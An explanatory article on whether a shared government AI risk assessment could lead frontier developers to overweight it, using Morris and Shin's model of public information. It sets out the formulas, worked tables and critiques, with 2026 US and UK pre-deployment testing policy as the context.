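# Overreliance on a shared public signal, and the social value of a common AI risk assessment

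## What is a common AI risk assessment, and what is the worry about it?

A common AI risk assessment is a single judgement of how dangerous an AI system is, which several developers use when they decide what to release. The most likely source is a government testing body. Economists have shown that information available to everyone can leave a group worse off, because people who want to act alike rely on it too heavily and neglect what they know themselves. The worry is that the same could happen to AI developers who share a government assessment, but this is an open and so far theoretical question.

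Suppose five developers are each about to release a model that may be able to break into company networks unaided. The models are similar, and the true danger of each, which nobody knows, is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each developer runs its own tests, gets its own score, and will release its model if its best estimate of the danger is below 55. Then a government laboratory tests the capability and sends one score to all five. The developers have reason to think the government's tests are better than theirs, so each gives the government's score twice the weight of its own. The table shows their estimates without a government score and with each of two scores the laboratory might have produced.

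| Developer | Own score only | Government's score is 62 | Government's score is 46 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 46 | 56.7 | 46.0 |
| B | 57 | 60.3 | 49.7 |
| C | 61 | 61.7 | 51.0 |
| D | 66 | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| E | 70 | 64.7 | 54.0 |
| Number that release | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Average squared miss | 68.4 | 9.4 | 94.7 |

When the five developers rely only on their own tests, four hold back and Developer A releases a model it should have kept. If the government publishes a score of 62, which is close to the truth, A holds back too. If it publishes a score of 46, all five release their models, including Developer E, whose own tests put the danger at 70.

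Economists call each developer's own score a private signal, meaning noisy evidence that only one actor sees. The government's score is a public signal, which means that everyone sees it and knows that the others see it. A developer who knows that four rivals have read the same score of 46 can therefore also guess what they will do.

Noise is the gap between a signal and the truth. In AI testing it might come from chance, from a test set that misses the dangerous cases, or from evaluators who fail to draw out everything a model can do. A signal with less noise is more precise. Its precision is one divided by the variance of its error, and the variance is the average squared error over many repetitions. The usual symbols are α for the precision of the public signal and β for the precision of each private signal. If the government's errors have a variance of 30 and each developer's have a variance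 of 60, then α is 1/30, β is 1/60, and the government's tests are twice as precise. If the errors are independent, the best estimate gives the public signal a weight of α/(α + β), which here is two-thirds, the same weight the five developers used. A larger weight would be overweighting, which means relying on the public signal more than its relative precision justifies as evidence about the facts.

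Welfare is the group's average payoff. In the simplest version, it is minus the average squared distance between what people do and what the truth called for. If the developers' estimates are also their actions, their welfare is the last row of the table with a minus sign in front. This measure is crude for AI because it treats a needless delay as just as bad as an equally large error in the dangerous direction, but it makes the argument exact.

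By this measure the five developers did nothing wrong, even in the last column, where they had bad luck with one verdict. Over many verdicts their average squared miss would be 20, against 60 if they relied on their own tests alone. The worry arises only if they give the government's score more than two-thirds of the weight. If they gave it nine-tenths, the average squared miss would rise to about 25, and after a score of 46 all five estimates would lie between 46 and 48.4, so their own tests would hardly affect the decision. But 25 is still far better than 60, so overweighting by itself does not make a public signal harmful. The group ends up worse off than with no public signal only under particular combinations of precision and motive.

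### Government testing in late 2026

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives government evaluators access to a model before its release, and the evaluators look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain has done this through its AI Security Institute since 2023. The United States has a much smaller testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the summer of 2026, the United States has also had a separate scheme under the intelligence and security agencies.

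President Trump created that scheme with Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because of its longer review window, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", selected organisations that get it before the public, possibly well before.

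Participation is voluntary, and by its own terms the order cannot be read as a basis for mandatory licensing. But the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) that developers who engage early may help shape the network of trusted partners and gain credibility with national security agencies.

The order resembles the example of the five developers in that a single benchmark and a single threshold apply to every developer that takes part. But agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so it is doubtful whether the result is a public signal in the economists' sense. Stanciuc (2026) also explained in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests concern hacking, so the known part of the scheme provides no common assessment of other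 risks, such as help with biological weapons.

Little else about the scheme is public. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the big developers had read the rules, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

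The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and in September received 132 pages, which showed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In the latest news on the matter, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined in November to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit.

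Apart from secrecy, another objection to the scheme is that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and no outside experts are in a position to catch errors. Mingyan Liu, who raised this objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, with the agencies making the final decision. In the example, the assessors' job would be to discover that the score of 46 should be 60 before five companies act on it. This would help only to the extent that the assessors make different mistakes from the NSA's, which is hard to guarantee if they start from the same benchmark.

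The order does not mention CAISSI by name. Garance Burke of the Associated Press wrote in November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), that the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Members of Congress began to ask why in August. The centre has no permanent leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told Burke that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

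An earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

Some work involving the centre has still come out during the halt in publication. In late October the data company Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. But a benchmark is a set of test questions, so it can't replace a published finding about a given model.

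ABC News reported that critics fear the move towards the White House will lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The critics' fear matters more for a common assessment, because political pressure to find models safe would bias every verdict in the same direction. Developers who treated the verdicts as neutral evidence would then all be too bold at the same time, whereas random noise in a government's scores would make developers sometimes too careful and sometimes too bold.

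### Washington and the British testers

Britain's institute gives developers a second opinion, which they nearly lost in the autumn of 2026. On September 22 Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported a senior US official's explanation that these were American companies and that Washington had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gave a more practical motive: the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models.

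On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give the British early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing before release would continue. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). In the meantime Anthropic had not shared its Mythos model with the institute.

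In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that the interruption lasted 17 days. They stress that the institute has no legal power to compel access and depends on the companies' goodwill. They also say its pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

If two governments test the same model independently and one gets a score of 46, the other will probably get a higher one. The developers can then tell that at least one score is inaccurate, which they couldn't do with only one tester. A rule that the Americans always test first would keep the second score, but might make it less informative if the British evaluators knew the American verdict and were inclined to defer to it.

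### The case for sharing a verdict, and the case against

Cases like Developer A's are the reason to want a common assessment. Among several developers with imperfect tests, one will often get results that are too reassuring, and a single release is enough to make a dangerous capability available. This becomes more likely as the number of developers grows, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A government score moves the most optimistic developer's estimate closer to the others'. It also comes from people who do not sell the model, whereas every developer has a commercial interest in believing its own low score.

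The argument against a common assessment is that the same score also lowers Developer E's estimate of the risk. Developer E has the best reason to hold back, but it may set its own evidence aside. All five developers would then make the same mistake, whereas without the score one would have made a mistake and four would have decided soundly. A developer might give the score more than the two-thirds weight that the evidence justifies for two reasons. If the other four are going to release, holding back would lose it customers. And if something goes wrong after a favourable government assessment, a company that followed the assessment can point to it. Both motives encourage a developer to do what the others will do, and the public signal is the best guide to that. This is the mechanism in the model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin that gave rise to the worry.

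The danger would be greatest where a verdict carries a lot of authority but is imprecise. This could happen in the United States. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government is not equipped to oversee frontier models on its own. The NSA may well be better equipped to judge hacking skills than Gupta suggests, but outsiders cannot check this while its benchmark stays classified.

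No study appears to have measured whether AI developers discount their own test results after a government verdict, or whether their errors become more alike. Liu's criticism of the NSA's double role comes closest, but it concerns mistakes inside the agency, not how companies would respond to them. The claim about developers is a conjecture drawn from economic theory. Testing it would require each developer's own results from before the verdict and its decision afterwards, but neither the companies nor the government currently publish enough for outsiders to compare the two.

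## Why would sensible actors give a public signal too much weight?

Sensible actors give a public signal too much weight when they want to match each other's actions as well as the truth, because the signal is evidence about what the others will do as well as about what is true. Morris and Shin (2002) showed this in *Social Value of Public Information*, with a model that economists still use as the starting point for the subject.

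The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investors to the entrants in a newspaper competition. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) quotes the passage at length. Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. To win, an entrant has to set personal taste aside and predict which faces the others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Economists call games of this kind beauty contests. Unlike Keynes's entrants, Morris and Shin's actors also care about getting the right answer.

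### A payoff with two parts

In the model, a very large number of actors each choose a number. Actor i's choice is a_i, and the truth, which nobody knows, is θ. Actor i's payoff is

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

The first part penalizes an actor for missing the truth. The second part is about matching the others. L_i is the average squared distance between actor i's choice and the choices of the whole group, and L̄ is the average of L_i over everyone. The coordination motive r, between 0 and 1, is the weight an actor puts on matching the others instead of the truth. At r = 0 only the truth counts, while at r = 3/4 matching the others counts three times as much as matching the truth.

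Because the payoff compares each actor's mismatch with the group's average mismatch, L̄, one actor's gain from matching is another's loss. Suppose a group had only three members, who choose 49, 49 and 52. The average squared distance from the group (counting the zero distance to oneself) is 3 for each of the first two and 6 for the third, so L̄ is 4. Before multiplying by r, the first two gain 1 each and the third loses 2, for a total of zero. If the third moved to 49, everyone would match perfectly, and the total would still be zero.

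So the group as a whole gets nothing from agreement. The average payoff depends only on how far the choices are from the truth, and dividing it by 1 − r gives the welfare measure from the example of the five developers, which is the negative of the average squared miss. The assumption that agreement is worth nothing to the group is a strong one. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) calls the L̄ term ad hoc, because it serves only to make the socially optimal coordination zero, and in many real settings a group benefits when its members act alike.

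To find what an actor will do, start with the fact that one choice among very many can't move the group's average choice, ā. The actor takes ā as given and wants to be close to two targets, θ with weight 1 − r and ā with weight r. When the penalties are squared distances, the best choice is the weighted average of the two targets. An actor who knows neither target uses its best estimate of each:

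a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ] + rE_i[ā]

Here E_i is actor i's expectation, given everything actor i has seen. Economists call such actions strategic complements, because each actor wants to do more of whatever the others do.

Actors can have a coordination motive without a taste for conformity. Morris and Shin point out that the same equation describes prices in an older model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas, in which producers on separate islands do not see each other's prices. In that model, r, the strength of the coordination motive, depends only on how strongly supply and demand respond to price.

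The matching motive does no harm in two special cases. If everybody knows θ, everybody chooses θ, so matching the others also means matching the truth. If the only evidence is a public signal with precision α, everybody chooses the value of the signal, the average squared error is 1/α, and a more precise signal always makes the group better off. Actors can overweight the public signal only if they also have private signals.

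### Solving for the weights

Let the public signal be y = θ + η and actor i's private signal be x_i = θ + ε_i. The errors η and ε_i follow bell curves around zero and are independent of each other, with precisions α and β as before. The actors have no other information about θ. A lone forecaster, who cares only about the truth, would weight each signal by its relative precision:

E_i[θ] = (αy + βx_i)/(α + β)

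The difficulty is that each actor's best choice depends on the average choice, which depends on how everyone else weighs the same signals. Morris and Shin solve this by guessing the form of the answer and then checking it. Suppose all the others give a weight κ to their private signals and 1 − κ to the public one. In a large group the private errors cancel out, so the average choice is ā = κθ + (1 − κ)y. Actor i doesn't know θ and puts E_i[θ] in its place. The best response then becomes

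a_i = (1 − r + rκ)E_i[θ] + r(1 − κ)y

The private signal x_i enters this equation only through E_i[θ], where it has the weight β/(α + β). So actor i gives its private signal a total weight of (1 − r + rκ)β/(α + β). If actor i is like everyone else, this must equal κ, the weight in the original guess. Setting the two equal and solving for κ gives

κ = (1 − r)β/(α + (1 − r)β)

The equilibrium, in which every actor's choice is the best response to the choices of the others, is therefore

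a_i = (αy + (1 − r)βx_i)/(α + (1 − r)β)

This formula differs from the lone forecaster's only by the factor 1 − r in front of β, so each actor behaves as if its private signal were less precise than it is. At r = 3/4, the actor treats that signal as a quarter as precise as it really is.

In the example of the five developers, the evidence justified a weight of two-thirds on the government's score. With r = 3/4 the formula gives eight-ninths, and for a weight of nine-tenths r would have to be 7/9. (The formula is for a large group, so for five companies it is only an illustration.)

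A signal can get some of this extra weight without coming from an official body, if its errors are correlated with those in other players' signals. Morris and Shin's *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (2002) includes a two-player version in which the errors in the private signals have correlation c. The private precision is then multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − rc) instead of 1 − r. With r = 3/4, this factor is 0.25 when the errors are independent, 0.4 when c is 0.5, and about 0.77 when c is 0.9. Players underweight their private signals less as the correlation rises, because each player's signal becomes a better guide to what the other will do.

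### Beliefs about beliefs

The algebra gives the right weights, but the reason anyone would want them is easier to see from Developer E's position. E's own tests gave a score of 70, the government's score was 46, and E's best estimate of the danger is 54. What should E think the others believe?

The other actors' private scores should centre on the truth, which E puts at 54. But they have also seen the public score of 46 and give it two-thirds of the weight, so E expects their average estimate to be a third of the way from 46 to 54, or about 48.7. E can then ask what the others think the average estimate is. They reason the same way, which pulls their answers towards 46 again, so E's answer is about 46.9. Another round gives 46.3. E's own score has a weight of 1/3 in E's estimate of the danger, 1/9 in the estimate of the average opinion and 1/27 in the round after that, and its weight keeps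 shrinking towards zero.

Economists use the term "higher-order beliefs" for beliefs about what other people believe. Each further round of guessing about others' beliefs moves closer to the public signal, because it is the one piece of evidence each actor knows the others have. In the simplest example, from Allen and colleagues, someone has a public and a private signal of equal value, with normally distributed errors. They give each signal half the weight when estimating the truth. The public signal's weight rises to 3/4 when they guess what others estimate, and to 7/8 in the next round.

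All these rounds matter to an actor in the beauty contest because it wants to match the average choice, which depends on what the others expect that average to be. Morris and Shin repeatedly substitute the best response into itself and find that the equilibrium choice is a weighted sum of all the rounds. The estimate of the truth has weight 1 − r, the estimate of the average opinion has weight (1 − r)r, the next round has weight (1 − r)r², and so on. For Developer E, with r = 3/4, the sum is 48.7. A higher r puts more weight on the later rounds, where private evidence has almost disappeared.

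They also use this sum to argue that no other equilibrium exists. Angeletos and Pavan found a gap in the proof, since the later rounds could in principle grow without limit. Bounding the possible actions closes the gap.

With a single person, the process would stop at the first step. My best guess today of what my best guess will be tomorrow is my best guess today, which statisticians call the law of iterated expectations. The law fails for average guesses across people who have different information. If it held for them, every round would give the same answer and each actor would choose its own best estimate of the truth, which in this model is also best for the group.

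Actors in the model can overreact to the public signal without believing anything false. E still thinks the danger is 54, and would honestly report that figure if asked, but acts on 48.7. Morris and Shin stress that the overreaction requires no wishful thinking or irrationality. A survey of actors' beliefs could therefore miss it entirely, and to detect it one would have to compare what they believe with what they do.

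### What the extra weight costs

In equilibrium, each actor misses the truth by a weighted sum of the public error and its own private error. Squaring the miss and averaging over many repetitions gives the expected loss:

(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))²

If everyone used the lone forecaster's weights, the loss would be 1/(α + β), the lowest possible with any weighting of the two signals. The table compares the two losses for r = 3/4 and β = 1 as the public signal becomes more precise.

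| Precision of public signal (α) | Weight the evidence justifies | Weight in equilibrium | Loss with justified weight | Loss in equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

In every row with a public signal, the equilibrium loss is higher than it needs to be, because overweighting always wastes information when r is above 0. The signal makes the group worse off than having no signal only when α is between 0 and 1/2. At 1/2 the group breaks even, and above 1/2 it gains, though less than it could have.

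The loss is a parabola in the weight on the public signal, with its lowest point at the justified weight. Because a parabola is symmetric, the loss at exactly twice the justified weight equals the loss at zero weight. A public signal therefore does net harm if actors give it more than twice the justified weight. They give it three times the justified weight at α = 1/8, exactly twice at α = 1/2, and 1.6 times at α = 1.

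The last row has the same ratio of precisions as the example of the five developers. With the equilibrium weights, their average squared miss would be about 24 instead of 20. The weight on the government score can't exceed 1, which is less than double the justified two-thirds, so a score that precise would still be better on average than none, however strongly the developers wanted to match each other.

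At α = 1/8, giving the public signal too much weight does more harm than one would expect from the weights alone. The public signal's error, which everyone shares, has a variance of 8, against 1 for each private signal. With the justified weights, the public error would account for one-ninth of a loss of 0.89. In equilibrium, it accounts for two-thirds of a loss of 1.33.

Angeletos and Pavan's analysis of best responses helps explain why the actors don't just agree to use the right weights. If everyone used the justified weight of 1/9, each actor's expected payoff would be −0.22. An actor who alone raised its weight to 0.185, the best response to the others' 1/9, would improve its payoff to −0.17 because it would predict the average choice better. But every actor has this incentive. Once they all use 0.185, the best response is 0.235, and once they all use that, it is 0.267. The weights keep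 rising towards 1/3, where nobody can gain by changing alone and everyone's expected payoff is −0.33. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, because each actor's sensible response to the others leaves them all worse off.

### The condition for harm

A government laboratory usually has to decide how good to make its tests, which is a different question from whether a signal beats no signal. Improving a public signal makes its errors smaller, but it also leads the actors to rely on it more. Morris and Shin differentiate the expected loss with respect to α and find that the added reliance wins, so that more public precision lowers welfare, when

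α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because actors give a very weak public signal about 1/(1 − r) times the weight it deserves, and this exceeds the harmful factor of two exactly when r exceeds 1/2. In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022), where actors choose how much private evidence to gather, harm is also possible when r is below 1/2.

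The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/8 at r = 3/4, which is why the loss in the table peaks at that precision. A different threshold determines whether the public signal does better than no public signal, which requires α/β to exceed 2r − 1. The next table applies the formulas to three values of r.

| Coordination motive (r) | More precision does harm while α/β is below | Signal is worse than none while α/β is below | Highest loss, if loss without the signal is 1 |
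| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2.78 |

With a coordination motive (r) of 0.6, the most harmful public signal raises the loss by only 4%. At 0.9, it nearly triples the loss. A public signal must then be at least 80% as precise as each private one for the group to do as well with it as without it. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on r, which is hard to measure outside a laboratory. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, objected that real public signals are rarely imprecise enough to meet Morris and Shin's condition for harm.

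The result doesn't require the signals' errors to follow a bell curve. In the web appendix, Morris and Shin analyze a case with two players, a truth that is either 0 or 1, and signals that are right or wrong. The players again give the public signal too much weight, and as r approaches 1 they rely on it alone. But making the public signal more reliable can do harm only if r is above 1/2 and each private signal is right at least about 97% of the time.

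Even then, the damage can be slight. When r = 3/4 and private signals are right 98% of the time, the paper's formulas imply that improving the public signal from a coin toss to one that is right 78% of the time raises the players' expected loss by only about 1.4%. In this version, overweighting looks like a robust result, and much more so than serious harm.

These models assume that all actors are alike, but real organisations differ. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that unequal positions in a network can be enough to reverse the effect of information on welfare.

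### Better private signals, and actors who want to differ

Better private signals always help in Morris and Shin's model. Actors give these signals too little weight, so improving the signals both reduces their errors and leads the actors to rely on them more.

However, the same improvement can turn a harmless public signal into a harmful one. In the row of the first table where α is 1/2, the group's loss is 1 with or without the public signal. If the private signals become four times as precise, the loss falls to 0.33 with the public signal, but it would fall to 0.25 without it.

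Morris and Shin conclude that the better informed the actors are, the more precise a public signal has to be to justify its release. When r is above 1/2 and the publisher can't exceed some maximum precision, the best policy is to publish either nothing or the most precise signal possible, and a signal of intermediate precision can be worse than both.

The effect reverses if the actors want to differ from each other. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when each actor wants to do less of whatever the others do more of. The standard example is firms deciding how much to produce. If a public report shows strong demand, each firm expects its rivals to expand and drive down the price, so it expands less than the report alone would justify. If the report is private, the firm's rivals haven't seen it and have less reason to expand.

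When actions are substitutes, Morris and Shin write the best response as a_i = E_i[θ] − ρE_i[ā], where ρ is positive. They solve it in the same way, and private precision now counts for 1 + ρ times its true value, instead of 1 − r times as with complements. If the two signals are equally precise and ρ is 1, the private signal gets two-thirds of the total weight instead of half. Angeletos and Pavan say that complements make the whole group move together with the errors in public information, whereas substitutes spread its members further apart.

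Leaning towards private evidence can also be the best plan for everyone. Morris and Shin cite a 1962 paper by Roy Radner about a team of two whose loss includes the product of their errors, so errors in the same direction produce a larger loss than errors in opposite directions. Although the members have the same goal, their best plan gives the public signal less weight than a lone forecaster would.

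## When does more public information lower welfare?

More public information lowers welfare when people rely on it more than is good for the group and the harm from this exceeds the benefit of knowing more. In Morris and Shin's model, this happens only if the public signal is much noisier than the private ones. If the group gains from agreement, more public information may never lower welfare. In some settings, though, even private information leaves everyone worse off.

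### How noisy does the signal have to be?

Svensson kept Morris and Shin's model and argued that its equations support openness. Under their condition for harm, α/β must be below 1/8 even at the worst value of r, so a small improvement in the public signal can lower welfare only if the variance of the public error is more than eight times that of each private error. This threshold rises from eight to 10⅔ times at r = 5/8 or r = 7/8.

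Svensson had central banks in mind. They spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private actor does, and Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that the Federal Reserve's forecasts had been more accurate than private ones. Svensson therefore considers it conservative to assume that public and private signals are equally precise. Under that assumption α/β is 1, which is at least eight times the level at which the harm stops. But the argument depends on how precise the agency's signal is relative to private ones, and an agency newer or less well funded than the Federal Reserve might not compare as well.

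The same assumption also implies that publishing is better than not publishing. Publishing does more good than harm if the public signal's precision exceeds β(2r − 1), which is always below β, the precision of each private signal. A public signal as precise as each private one therefore meets this condition, however much people want to match each other.

Svensson adds that complete silence isn't a real option, because people always share some evidence already. This further lowers the precision that public information must reach to improve welfare. If r = 3/4 and β = 1, and everyone already shares evidence with a precision of 0.05, the average squared miss is 1.25, compared with 1 if they shared nothing. An agency that raises the total public precision to 0.25 brings the average squared miss back to 1.25, and any higher precision reduces it. If people had shared nothing at the start, the agency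 would have had to reach 0.5 to bring the miss back to its starting value of 1. If they already share evidence with a precision of 1/8 or more, every increase in precision helps.

Both sides of this exchange treat the precision of private signals as fixed. In Ui (2014), *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, actors instead pay for more precise private signals. More public information then always raises welfare if the cost rises linearly with precision, but otherwise it can lower welfare.

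### Errors that several signals share

In a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accept Svensson's conclusions but point out that the hurdle for publishing is high when r is close to 1. They write that whether real signals clear it is an empirical matter and depends on the context.

They also question an assumption that Svensson had kept, namely that all errors are independent. If a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold, everybody's evidence may be wrong in the same direction, including the central bank's. Their example has two actors with r = 1/2, whose private signals are

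x_i = θ + ½z + ½ε_i

Here z is the error in the conventional wisdom, which both actors share, and ε_i is actor i's own error. Each has a variance of 1. The central bank can obtain two readings of the truth. One is θ + ωz, where ω measures how badly the conventional wisdom contaminates it. The other is θ + ε_c, where the error ε_c also has a variance of 1 and is independent of everything else. The bank can publish its best estimate from both readings or publish θ + ε_c alone.

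Suppose ω = 1. The two readings are then equally precise, so the bank's best estimate is their average, θ + ½z + ½ε_c, with an error variance of 0.5. The independent reading alone has an error variance of 1, so it is half as precise, but the actors do better with it than with the average.

To see this, solve for the equilibrium as in the basic model. When the bank uses both readings, each actor gives its private signal the weight

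k = 2ω(2ω − 1)/(7ω² − 4ω + 3)

and gives the public signal the rest. At ω = 1 this is 1/3. As ω grows without limit, the bank's best estimate comes to ignore the contaminated reading, and k approaches 4/7. That is therefore the weight on the private signal when the bank publishes only the independent reading.

With the averaged signal, each actor misses the truth by ½z + ⅙ε_i + ⅓ε_c. Squaring the coefficients and adding them gives a loss of 14/36, or 0.389. With the independent reading, each actor misses by (2z + 2ε_i + 3ε_c)/7, and the loss is 17/49, or 0.347. The table also gives the losses the actors would have if they cared only about the truth.

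| What the bank publishes | Variance of public error | Weight the evidence justifies | Weight in equilibrium | Loss with justified weight | Loss in equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average of both readings | 0.5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.375 | 0.389 |
| Independent reading only | 1 | 1/3 | 3/7 | 0.333 | 0.347 |

The more precise signal does worse because of z. The averaged signal and the private signals each contain half of z, so any mixture of them does too, and z adds 0.25 to the loss. The independent reading contains no z, so mixing it with the private signals reduces z's contribution to the loss to 0.08.

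Overweighting explains almost none of this result. It raises the loss by about 0.014 in both cases, and the noisier signal would still give a lower loss if both actors used the ideal weights. A lone forecaster would also prefer the noisier signal. The example is therefore a good argument against judging a public signal by its precision alone, but it is weak evidence for the original claim that people who want to match each other misuse public information.

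A small change to the example does support that claim. Suppose the bank publishes the two readings side by side, still with ω = 1. The contaminated reading now adds no evidence about the truth, so the best estimate gives it zero weight. But it helps each actor guess the other's private signal, because both contain z, so in equilibrium the actors give it a weight of one-fifth. The loss is 0.36, compared with 0.347 if the bank had withheld the contaminated reading.

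Svensson responded to the example in a footnote. If the bank gets its contaminated reading by averaging private signals, then ω = 1/2 is the natural value, because the individual errors cancel out and half of z remains. Publishing the best estimate then raises welfare. The formulas give a loss of only 0.2, and both actors adopt the bank's figure outright, as the evidence justifies. The contaminated reading is worth including only if ω is below about 0.8.

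### How much agreement is good for the group?

Svensson's critique and the reply both measure welfare by the average squared error. Angeletos and Pavan consider other payoffs and show that the effect of more public information on welfare depends on how much the group benefits from agreement.

A planner who could tell every actor how to weigh its evidence, but couldn't pass evidence from one actor to another, would find that the best rule for the group has the same form as the equilibrium, with a different number in place of r. Angeletos and Pavan call this number, r*, the socially optimal degree of coordination. It is the weight on matching others that would be best for the group if every actor had it. In equilibrium the public signal gets a weight of α/(α + (1 − r)β), while the planner would give it α/(α + (1 − r*)β). Actors therefore rely too much on public information if r is above r*,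 and too little if r is below it.

The value of r* depends on the relative cost of two kinds of error. The group's average choice can miss its target because of the error in the public signal, which economists call volatility. And the members can scatter around their average because of their private errors, which economists call dispersion. In the model,

r* = 1 − (cost of volatility)/(cost of dispersion)

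where each cost is for the same amount of variance. If the two cost the same, r* is 0. If dispersion costs twice as much, r* is 1/2. If volatility costs more, r* is negative, and the group would want its members to lean towards their private signals.

In Morris and Shin's model, a miss of a given size lowers welfare by the same amount whether it comes from a shared or a private error, so r* = 0 whatever the value of r. This is because the L̄ term makes each actor's gain from matching the others come at other actors' expense. Without that term, each actor's payoff is −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − rL_i. Nobody behaves differently, because a single actor among very many can't influence L̄. But r* rises to 2r/(1 + r), which is greater than r. For example, when r = 3/4, r* is 6/7.

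The next table shows how this changes the most harmful public signal in the basic model at r = 3/4 and β = 1.

| | No public signal | Public signal with α = 1/8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average squared miss | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average squared distance between two members | 2 | 0.89 |
| Average payoff if agreement is worth nothing to the group | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Average payoff if every member's gain from agreement counts | −1.75 | −1.00 |

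The actors make the same choices in the last two rows and miss the truth by the same amounts. Whether the signal harmed them depends on whether their agreement has any value. The fact that people overreact to a public signal is therefore very little evidence about whether they would be better off without it.

But more public information can hurt even a group that values agreement if its members differ in how they are connected. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* includes everyone's gain from matching others in its measure of welfare, and finds that public information always helps when all members are equally connected. It can do harm when many people follow a small group whose members mainly follow each other.

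The paper's simplest example has three people. Ann wants to match both the truth and Bob. Bob and Carol want to match the truth and each other, and neither cares what Ann does. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.4 on matching Bob, while Bob and Carol put 0.95 on matching each other. Each private signal has a precision of 1 and is nine times as precise as the public one, so someone who only wanted to match the truth would give the public signal a weight of 0.1. By the paper's formulas, Bob and Carol give it 0.69. Ann gives it 0.35 because she wants to match Bob.

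Publication raises Bob's and Carol's payoffs from −1.95 to about −0.40, because they now agree much more closely. Ann's falls from −1.40 to about −1.54, because Bob has moved away from the truth and she wants to be near both him and the truth. The three together still gain, but with 23 or more people in Ann's position, the followers' losses would exceed the pair's gains. In this kind of network, too, the public signal has to be quite poor to do harm, since Ann can lose only if each private signal is more than about 4.2 times as precise as the public one.

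### Accuracy and commonality

A better public signal improves everyone's estimate of the truth and also makes their errors more alike. Angeletos and Pavan separate the two effects. Accuracy is the precision of an actor's best estimate, α + β. Commonality is the correlation between the errors in different actors' estimates, which equals α/(α + β) when the signals' errors are independent. A better private signal also raises accuracy, but it lowers commonality.

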